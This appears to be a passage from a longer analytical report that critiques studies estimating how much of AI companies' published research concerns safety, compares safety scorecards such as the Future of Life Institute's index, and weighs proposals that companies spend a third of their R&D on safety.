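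To find the safety papers, Strauss and colleagues first searched for words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy", "evaluation" and "trust". About half of the papers contained at least one of them. A language model then read each title and abstract, rejected most of these papers, and assigned each of the rest to one of eight categories.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | measuring what models can do, how they behave and where they fail |
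| Alignment | making models follow human values and intentions, and be helpful |
| Interpretability and transparency | explaining how models reach their answers |
| Privacy and security | attacks on models, misuse, data leaks and theft of models |
| Ethics and bias | unfair treatment of groups of people |
| Policy and governance | laws, standards and company rules |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | addictive, flattering or manipulative products, and commercial misuse |
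| Multi-agent and agentic safety | harm from AI systems that act by themselves or interact with each other |

This is close to the broad definition of safety, and in places broader. The testing category includes performance benchmarks, so a paper that mainly measures a model's capabilities could count as safety research. When the study appeared in the journal IEEE Access in 2026, Strauss and colleagues described the same 1,178 papers as "AI risk and reliability" research, which is a better name.

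The sorting would be hard to repeat exactly because, in different parts of the working paper, Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models as the one they used.

### Why the totals do not add up

Many papers have authors from several institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with half the paper and half its citations. After this adjustment, a table in their appendix lists 255 safety papers and 1,272 papers on "all generative AI" for the companies, and 438 and 3,140 for the universities. The safety shares are therefore 20% for the companies and 14% for the universities.

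Both percentages are wrong because the rows labelled "all generative AI" leave out the safety papers. The study's main results table gives totals of 1,527 for the companies and 3,578 for the universities, which equal the "all generative AI" counts (1,272 and 3,140) plus the safety papers (255 and 438). The unadjusted counts have the same problem, since the 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers add up to the headline total of 9,439 only if the 1,178 safety papers are included.

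| | Safety | Other | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, adjusted for authorship | 255 | 1,272 | 1,527 | 16.7% |
| Universities, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 3,140 | 3,578 | 12.2% |
| Companies, unadjusted | 383 | 2,157 | 2,540 | 15.1% |
| Universities, unadjusted | 795 | 6,104 | 6,899 | 11.5% |

Strauss and colleagues give the adjusted shares in a footnote as 16% for the companies and 12% for the universities, which supports this reading of the tables. The company figure should round to 17%, so they may have dropped the decimals. The correction shrinks the companies' lead over the universities in safety share from six percentage points to four or five.

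### OpenAI's part in the study

OpenAI has 64 papers after the adjustment, or about one a month, which is only 4% of the companies' total. Google has 969, or 63%, so its papers largely determine the companies' average safety share of 17%. If none of OpenAI's papers were about safety, the other four companies would have a safety share of 17.4%, compared with 13.1% if all of them were. Both figures are plausible, so the average is almost no help in estimating OpenAI's share.

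OpenAI has published few papers, but they average 278 citations each (17,709 in total), the most of the 11 institutions. Google averages 72, and the University of Washington, the highest of the universities, averages 30. Strauss and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities.

OpenAI's citation total should be much higher still. The InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, seems to be missing from the data. Strauss and colleagues list an earlier version, but with no citations. Adding the 13,000 would bring OpenAI's total to about 30,700, so this omission removed roughly two-fifths of the company's citations. Citation counts would therefore be an unreliable basis for estimating OpenAI's safety share. Useful methods also attract citations whether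 or not people use them for safety.

The study is more informative about what the companies leave out. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on eight subjects where real use carries a high risk of harm, including misinformation, medicine, finance, persuasion and false answers. Only 67 of the 1,527 company papers, or 4%, dealt with any of them. Eight were about misinformation and six about behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. None covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

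Strauss and colleagues attribute this gap to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Another likely reason is that staff who fight fraud or moderate content rarely write research papers. Published papers are a particularly poor measure of safety in the broad sense because the companies do much of this work without publishing it.

The total number of papers also fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which was holding research back to keep a competitive edge, according to a *Financial Times* report. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, and they had no competing chatbots. Part of the fall may be because OpenAlex had not yet recorded all the papers from 2024. If the database was slower to record some kinds of paper than others, a yearly safety share would be unreliable for those years.

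### A curve through the blog posts

*How much of AI labs' research is safety* checks whether the companies' output matches their reputations. It says people in AI safety circles generally rank Anthropic first, with DeepMind and OpenAI tied behind it. It also takes the view that safety's share of research should be very high.

A program collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in DeepMind's online index, which starts in 2023. Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, estimated from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a separate curve for each company.

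The curve gives the probability, *p*, that an item published on a given date is about safety. The fitting program multiplies together *p* for each safety item and 1 − *p* for every other item, and finds the curve that makes this product largest. If a company published three items on the same day and two were about safety, the product would be *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is two-thirds, the share one would get by counting.

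With many dates, the method joins straight segments into one continuous line. The segments are usually straight in the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which keeps the share between 0% and 100%. Because the segments join, posts from 2022 and 2024 help determine the estimate for 2023. That is useful when a year has only six posts, but it assumes that the share changed gradually. If OpenAI had abruptly stopped writing about safety in one month, the curve would show a gradual decline. The curve is least certain at its ends, including 2025, the year of most interest, because there are posts on only one side.

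The author reported three trends:

- OpenAI's safety share was rising, and the company looked much better than its reputation.
- DeepMind's share seemed to be rising slightly, but much of its output was about applications and experimental capabilities.
- Anthropic's share had a "very robust downwards trend", which was the biggest surprise.

The curves are charted, but the text gives no percentages. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

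*How much of AI labs' research is safety* treats every item as equal, although a blog post on a company's front page means something different from an entry in an index of papers. Its author acknowledged this weakness and others. The author thought DeepMind's share reflected its researchers' time better than the other two companies' shares did, and that OpenAI set a higher bar for a post than Anthropic. In the version on LessWrong, an online forum, the author added that the companies' 90% intervals overlap or almost overlap. This makes it hard to be confident in a ranking.

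### How little 59 posts can show

Fifty-nine posts over ten years is about six a year. If three of the six posts in one year were about safety, the share would be 50%, with a 90% interval from about 15% to 85%. A company with an underlying share of 15% would have about a 5% chance of producing three or more safety posts out of six, and one with an underlying share of 85% would have about a 5% chance of producing three or fewer.

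The intervals below use invented numbers of safety posts, chosen so that the share is always about half.

| Posts | Of these, about safety | 90% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (one average year at OpenAI) | 3 | 15% to 85% |
| 59 (OpenAI's total) | 30 | 39% to 62% |
| 86 (Anthropic's total) | 43 | 41% to 59% |
| 233 (DeepMind's total) | 117 | 45% to 56% |

Even with all 59 posts, the interval for OpenAI's average share over the decade is more than 20 points wide, and measuring a trend takes more data than measuring an average. If 9 of OpenAI's first 29 posts and 15 of its last 30 had been about safety, the share would have risen from 31% to 50%. The 90% interval for that change would run from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 40, so the data would still be consistent with no change.

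Year-to-year comparisons are even less reliable. If two of six posts were about safety one year and four of six the next, the share would double. But if chance alone decided which year each of those 12 posts fell in, a difference at least this large would occur 57% of the time.

The author used the share of the 59 posts that were about safety to learn about OpenAI's priorities. Even if the 59 posts are everything OpenAI put on its blog, that share is an uncertain measure of priorities, because a company with unchanged priorities could easily publish two safety posts in one year and four in the next, depending on which projects happened to finish. With a complete set of posts, the share has no sampling error as a description of the blog itself.

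The 59 posts are also probably far short of OpenAI's full output. Strauss and colleagues credited the company with 64 papers in little more than five years, even though they counted only its share of each joint paper. The blog posts are therefore a selection made by OpenAI. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it would be just as narrow if OpenAI's press office had picked the safety research most likely to impress the public.

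### Sorting research by its title

Titles are quick to sort, but they often don't show what the research was for. OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* was a major alignment project, but its title could equally belong to a paper about a better summarising tool. Anthropic has published alignment research under titles such as "Putting up Bumpers" and "Subliminal Learning". A language model might recognise a well-known title from its training data, but is less likely to recognise one from late 2025.

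Rounding makes this worse. If Gemini gave each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, one would expect about four safety posts, but rounding would count none. At 60% each, rounding would count all ten instead of about six. Adding up the probabilities would have avoided this problem.

Labelling errors in both directions tend to flatten a trend. Suppose the language model correctly labels 80% of safety posts and wrongly labels 10% of other posts as safety. The measured share is then 10% plus 0.7 times the true share, so a true rise from 10% to 60% would look like a rise from 17% to 52%.

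If such errors were constant, OpenAI's real improvement could be larger than the curve suggests. But the errors may have changed over time, because OpenAI had more reason to put words like "safety" and "alignment" in its titles as public interest in AI safety grew. The language model would then have correctly classified more of OpenAI's safety posts in later years, and the curve would have risen even if the research had not changed.

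The author published the classifications after a forum reader asked for them, so others can check the labels against the full posts. A careful reader could check all 59 in a day or two. This would remove most of the error from classifying posts by their titles, but not the error from having so few posts.

### Comparing the companies

The comparison with Anthropic has a more serious problem, because the program appears to have missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. A reader of *How much of AI labs' research is safety* pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only there. The reader listed 15 examples, gathered by a language model, and wrote that there were many others. The author accepted the criticism and said a second version would be needed.

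The missing posts could change the result substantially. If 30 of Anthropic's 86 posts were about safety, its share would be 35%, and adding 15 safety posts would raise it to 45%. Their timing matters even more than their number, because missing safety posts mainly from the later years would make the share appear to fall even if it had not. At least some of the missing posts date from 2025, including the report on a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. The decline at Anthropic is therefore the least trustworthy of the three trends, although the author called it very robust.

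The share may still have declined somewhat. The author suggested that Anthropic's safety research had held steady while its product teams, such as the one behind its coding tool Claude Code, became more vocal. In that case, safety would make up a smaller share of what Anthropic publishes, but this would not mean that the company was doing less for safety.

DeepMind's safety share is hard to compare with OpenAI's because of DeepMind's scientific research. One commenter noted that DeepMind does far more work unrelated to Gemini, its main family of language models, than OpenAI or Anthropic do outside theirs. DeepMind can publish a paper on biology without helping a competitor build a chatbot, so such papers add to its total. If 23 of its 233 papers were about safety, the share would be 10%. If 100 of the others were scientific papers, leaving them out would raise the share to 17%. That would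 be a fairer comparison with OpenAI, though 10% would be the correct share for DeepMind's published research as a whole.

The same commenter thought that public data could not answer the most important question, how much of the research on the most advanced language models goes to safety. The author had expected successful capabilities research to become public after about six months. The commenter replied that the leading companies rarely publish research that would improve such models, while many still publish safety research with commercial uses.

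If safety is 10% of a company's research, and the company is five times as likely to publish a safety project as any other, safety will make up about 36% of its published papers. The odds that a project is about safety are 1 to 9 across all the company's research. Multiplying them by five, the ratio of the two publication rates, gives odds of 5 to 9 among published papers.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows that multiplier, and it could be below one. The commenter's account suggests that published shares exaggerate safety work at all three companies, while Kokotajlo's account of a chilling effect on research about AGI risks suggests that OpenAI's share understates it. Safety researchers at DeepMind told the author that they found it comparatively hard to get resources or permission to publish. If that is typical, DeepMind's published share may understate its safety work relative to its rivals'.

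### Why the two studies can disagree

It would be a mistake to set the 17% that Strauss and colleagues found for companies beside a point on the fitted curves.

| | Strauss and colleagues | *How much of AI labs' research is safety* |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one item | a paper or research post, divided among its authors' employers | a post or paper, however many people worked on it |
| OpenAI's items | 64, from 2020 to March 2025 | 59, from 2016 to 2025 |
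| What the total includes | research on generative AI | everything on the blog or in the index |
| What counts as safety | eight categories, including bias, privacy and policy | whatever the language model takes to be safety |
| What the language model read | title and abstract | title |
| Shares reported in the text | one average each for companies and universities | none; trends over time |

The definition of safety research probably makes the largest difference. Strauss and colleagues count papers on copyright, new benchmarks and racial bias in hiring software as safety research, but a language model that has to choose between "safety", "capabilities" and "other" might well put them under "other".

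The two studies also count joint papers differently. When one OpenAI researcher helps nine academics with a safety paper, OpenAI gets credit for a tenth of the paper in one study and probably none in the other, because the company is unlikely to feature the paper on its blog. A major OpenAI project with 50 authors counts as one item in both.

The studies do not clearly conflict where they can be compared. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies together published much more research on alignment and testing in the later years, which is consistent with a rising share at OpenAI. But OpenAI accounted for only 4% of the papers, so its share could have fallen without changing that result.

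### The trend in the wider field

Safety research has grown as a share of papers across the field, so a rising share at OpenAI would be less remarkable. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was 1.5%, and it reached 4.0% in 2024.

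Research on AI ethics, such as discrimination and privacy, stayed between about 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213. Silva argues that the field's idea of safety leaves out harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers from the six years named Black communities in its abstract, and only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

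Silva deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, centred on highly capable AI systems that are misaligned, misused or uncontrollable, and put general reliability work in a separate class. To show how much the definition matters, Silva compared the results with those of a study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller that used a broader one. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research, only 27% counted as safety under Silva's rules. If the same proportion held for the company papers in the study by Strauss and colleagues, their 17% would shrink to less than 5%. The companies' true figure is probably higher, because they concentrate on alignment more than academics do, but much of the 17% could still depend on the definition.

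The checks on the labels were also much more thorough than for the blog posts. A language model read every title and abstract, and another version reread the likely safety and ethics papers to remove those where safety or ethics was only a side note. Silva then had a model from a different company repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases, and on whether safety or ethics was central to it in 85%. One of the study's authors settled the disagreements, siding with the original label 73% of the time. This method can't catch papers that both models misread in the same way, but errors of this size could not plausibly produce a 13-fold rise.

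Conference papers give an incomplete picture of safety research. Silva excluded workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, so the count would miss much of what OpenAI and Anthropic publish on their own websites. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Only two of the 2,182 were mainly about control, the area in which IAPS had found no company papers. The lack of company papers on control seems less peculiar to those companies given that almost nobody else was presenting work on it at the main conferences.

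OpenAI's safety share could have risen with the field's, without any special decision by its leaders, because its researchers attend these conferences, hire from the same universities and respond to the same fashions. To show that OpenAI had become more committed than its peers, its share would have to be rising faster than the field's, and 59 posts cannot establish that. A fall at Anthropic would go against the field's trend, but a company that starts with a high share has more room to fall than to rise, and a laboratory founded by people worried about safety would probably publish relatively less about it once it also had products to sell.

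## Safety scorecards and proposed spending targets

Several groups outside the industry grade AI companies on safety. They consider published research, safety policies, test results, lawsuits and how much each company discloses. The most detailed of these scorecards, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), gave OpenAI a C in July. That index and its two main counterparts, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch, do not grade companies on the share of staff, money or compute they devote to safety.

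### What the scorecards grade

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year it gathers evidence about the leading AI companies, most recently on 37 indicators in six domains, and sends it to a panel of experts. Each reviewer grades the companies in the domains they know best and decides how to weight each indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F 0.

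SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. It uses 65 criteria, and a company scores 0% on any principle its document does not mention, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also applied 65 weighted criteria to 12 companies' documents, adapting principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

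AI Lab Watch is a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, who also compiled the list of company safety papers. Stein-Perlman (2025) gives each company a percentage score in several categories, including sharing information about risks and planning for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon.

The table lists the Future of Life Institute's overall grades, including those from the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025). It also lists SaferAI's overall scores and two of AI Lab Watch's categories.

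| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, sharing risk information, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, planning, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) | 35% | 35% | 14% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) | 33% | 32% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) | 20% | 13% | 26% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) | 22% | 0% | 0% |
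| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) | 18% | 28% | 0% |

SaferAI has updated its ratings since July 2025, so the order in its column may be out of date. A lab's ranking can also depend heavily on the category. In the two AI Lab Watch columns, OpenAI is far ahead of DeepMind on sharing information but far behind it on planning.

Anthropic comes first in four of the five columns, but the scorecards are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, and based its count of safety papers on Stein-Perlman's collection. An error in either source could therefore appear in two scorecards.

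### Why OpenAI got a C

OpenAI's best grade in July 2026 was a B- for information sharing. It received a C+ for risk assessment and for its safety framework, and a C for current harms and for governance. It received a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored higher in that domain.

The reviewers praised OpenAI for testing its models for a broad range of risks. They criticised it for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, and they considered a wrongful-death lawsuit alleging that the company removed safeguards over time. These judgements are about conduct and policy, so a company could do well or badly on them whatever the size of its safety team.

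OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03 points, just enough to take it below 2.3. If five reviewers graded each domain, three of them could have caused that drop by lowering a single OpenAI grade from a B to a B-. The institute also added two indicators between the editions, and two reviewers left the panel while one joined. The change in grade is therefore no evidence that OpenAI's safety work got worse. (One passage of the July report still calls 2.28 a C+, but its tables give a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).)

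The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grade does not reflect the Hugging Face breach, the reorganisation of OpenAI's safety teams or the firing of three safety researchers.

Two of the 37 indicators, both in the existential safety domain, come close to measuring resources. One is the number of technical safety papers a company has published, and the other is its support for outside researchers, including grants, mentoring and access to models. If a reviewer weighted all four indicators in that domain equally, each would determine only about 4% of the overall grade.

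For the indicator on outside support, the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI had committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $7.5 million roughly every 80 minutes. The grant could still matter a great deal to the researchers who receive it.

### What the companies were asked about staff

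In April 2026 the institute sent the companies a questionnaire. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. xAI had answered the previous questionnaire, while Meta had not. Whether a company answers is one of the indicators, so not answering can lower its grade.

One question asked each company to list the teams that focus mainly on technical AI safety research and give the approximate number of full-time equivalents on each, counting every person once. It also asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from research on future systems. Other counts of OpenAI's safety staff range from 15 to about 200 people, and full answers would have resolved much of that disagreement.

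Only Z.ai gave a team size, "10+", and described that team's work as immediate product safety. OpenAI named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese, and eight subteams and projects, including Preparedness, interpretability and "safety oversight & control". Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving their sizes. OpenAI's list soon went out of date because the company reorganised its safety teams that summer.

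The institute did not ask for the number of researchers or the total R&D budget, so even with complete answers, calculating safety's share of either would have required totals from another source. It also did not ask how much money or compute the company spends on its own safety research.

OpenAI did volunteer that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to technical solutions for "AI resilience". The Foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion of this in the 12 months from March 2026. This second area includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but OpenAI did not say how much of the money would go to AI resilience. If it received a tenth of the first $1 billion, that would be $100 million, or more than 13 times the Alignment Project grant.

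### Stanford's index of transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, comes closer to covering safety's share of a company's resources. The December 2025 edition gave companies up to 100 points for disclosing facts about their main model and how they built it. One indicator covers how the developer divided compute among the teams that worked on the model, and another covers how it organised the staff.

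Few companies disclose much about their models. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the compute they used for training, and how people use their models after release.

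IBM's score suggests that a large company can answer most of these questions without serious harm. But IBM is not competing to build the most capable models, so it has less to lose by revealing how it uses its chips. A company could also earn every point for compute and staff without revealing what share of them goes to safety, because the index covers the work on one model.

### Does a high grade go with a high safety share?

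One can compare the Index scores with the staff figures from Glass.ai and Zico Kolter. The table also shows the institute's paper counts for 2023 to May 2026 divided by each company's March 2026 headcount. These rates are rough because all three companies with available headcounts grew during the period.

| Company | Index score | Safety share of staff | Safety papers | Papers per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
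| Anthropic | 2.66 | 3.8% (Glass.ai) | 46 | 15 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 4.4% (Kolter) | 28 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | – | 40 | 10 |
| Meta | 1.32 | – | 9 | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | – | 0 | 0 |

Staff shares are available for only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI has the higher share but the lower score. The comparison is unreliable because the two shares come from different counts, and a low estimate of Glass.ai's own figure for OpenAI would put its share below Anthropic's.

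xAI fits the idea that grades follow resources, because its team for preventing major harms was tiny for most of 2025 and it received a failing grade. A company with almost no safety staff will struggle to run the tests and write the policies that the reviewers look for. But that does not show that a company with 200 safety staff would get a better grade by hiring 200 more.

Ranking four companies by papers per employee gives the same order as ranking them by Index score, except that OpenAI and DeepMind swap places. Four of the 24 possible orderings match the Index at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a match one time in six. Three or four companies are too few to establish a correlation. The test is also slightly circular, because the reviewers saw the paper counts before grading.

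The counts are more useful for following OpenAI over time. The Future of Life Institute lists 2 safety papers from the company in 2023, 12 in 2024, 9 in 2025 and 5 in the first five months of 2026. OpenAI's reported headcount roughly tripled between mid-2024 and November 2025, so it went from about 12 safety papers per 1,000 staff to about 3. Its safety researchers may have been just as productive, since much of the hiring was in other departments. The institute also took over the collection from Stein-Perlman in mid-2025 and may have applied his rules a little differently. Still, the figures give no sign that safety publishing grew as fast as the company.

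### The call for a third of research budgets

The scorecards do not measure resources, so they cannot show whether a company meets a spending target. The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors. The article called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Co-authors Stuart Russell, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger later sat on the panel that graded OpenAI in 2026.

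Bengio and colleagues argued that companies were putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far too few into making it safe. They cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that problems such as making models honest and understanding their internal workings would probably persist as models improved, and that training bigger models would not solve them. Such research takes time, so it has to begin before the most dangerous systems exist.

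In 2025 Hinton applied the same fraction to compute, telling CBS News that safety research should get about a third of AI companies' computing power. CBS News asked the companies what share they used for it, and none gave a number.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and a third of that alone would have been about $1.7 billion. By comparison, the highest estimate of the 2023 pledge's value is $500 million a year.

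#### Could safety research use the money?

One objection is that there are too few safety researchers to spend so much well. If OpenAI had divided $1.7 billion among the 16 AGI safety researchers that Daniel Kokotajlo counted in mid-2024, each would have had more than $100 million of compute. Even if OpenAI had shared it among the roughly 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 field census, each would have had about $2.8 million. Companies might respond to a spending target by funding weak projects or hiring researchers away from universities and non-profits, which would raise their safety share without adding much to the world's safety research.

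Supporters can reply that much of the money would go on chips. Testing a method on a large model is expensive however few people do it, and Superalignment's researchers complained of too little compute. Companies could also fund outside groups and increase the share gradually. If safety received 3% of a budget and the share doubled every year, it would reach a third in about three and a half years. But if the budget grew as fast as OpenAI's compute spending has been growing, about 2.7-fold a year, safety spending would have to grow more than fivefold a year.

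The objection is strong against an immediate jump to a third, but weak against a large increase from today's level.

#### Would companies relabel existing work?

A company can meet a one-third target by doing more safety research or by relabelling existing work as safety. The target makes relabelling easy because its wording, "safety and ethical use", is close to the broad definition of safety. In the earlier example of a hypothetical later model, counting all the reinforcement learning as safety would be enough to meet the target.

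If OpenAI monitored all of its compute at the overhead it has reported, it would also get halfway to a one-third safety spending target without funding any new alignment research.

An outside auditor could limit the relabelling of other spending as safety by applying a published definition, with separate targets for research, monitoring and product safety. Financial auditors already do similar work when they check how companies classify costs. But safety is harder to define than rent or wages, and any rule for dividing the cost of training that improves both safety and the product would be partly arbitrary.

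#### Is a third the right share?

Nobody knows what share would be enough, and Bengio and colleagues did not derive their one-third figure from an estimate of how much research the problem needs. Spending a third could waste billions of dollars that might have paid for medical research if alignment is fairly easy, and could still be too little if it is very hard.

One reply is that an inexact target can still show whether companies should spend more. If the right share is anywhere above 10%, existing staff counts suggest that companies are well below it. Someone who thinks that too little safety research could lead to a catastrophe, while too much would only waste money, should also prefer to aim high. This argument assumes that the extra money would reduce the risk, so it is only as strong as the answer to the objection that there are too few researchers.

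Competition is another difficulty. A company that spent a third of its R&D budget on safety could fall behind a rival that spent 3%. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. A spending pledge without legal force would probably be weakened or dropped too.

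A legal minimum for every large developer would reduce the disadvantage, at least within the countries that adopted it. Regulators would first need to know what companies spend now.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires a company to disclose how much it spends on safety or how many people work on it. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of both laws and Illinois SB 315 as background, but none of its 37 indicators covers a company's own safety budget.

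The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much compute they used to train each one. They must give this record to regulators on request, but they do not have to publish it or state how much of the compute went to safety.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary code accompanying the Act, as OpenAI has, promise to give the people responsible for severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and compute. The code sets no minimum and does not require companies to publish the amounts. A regulator could ask OpenAI whether its safety teams have enough resources, but the public might not see the answer.

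If OpenAI lists its shares, American securities law will require it to disclose its headcount and its spending on research and development. Outsiders would then have reliable totals for calculating safety's share, but the rules do not require a separate figure for safety.
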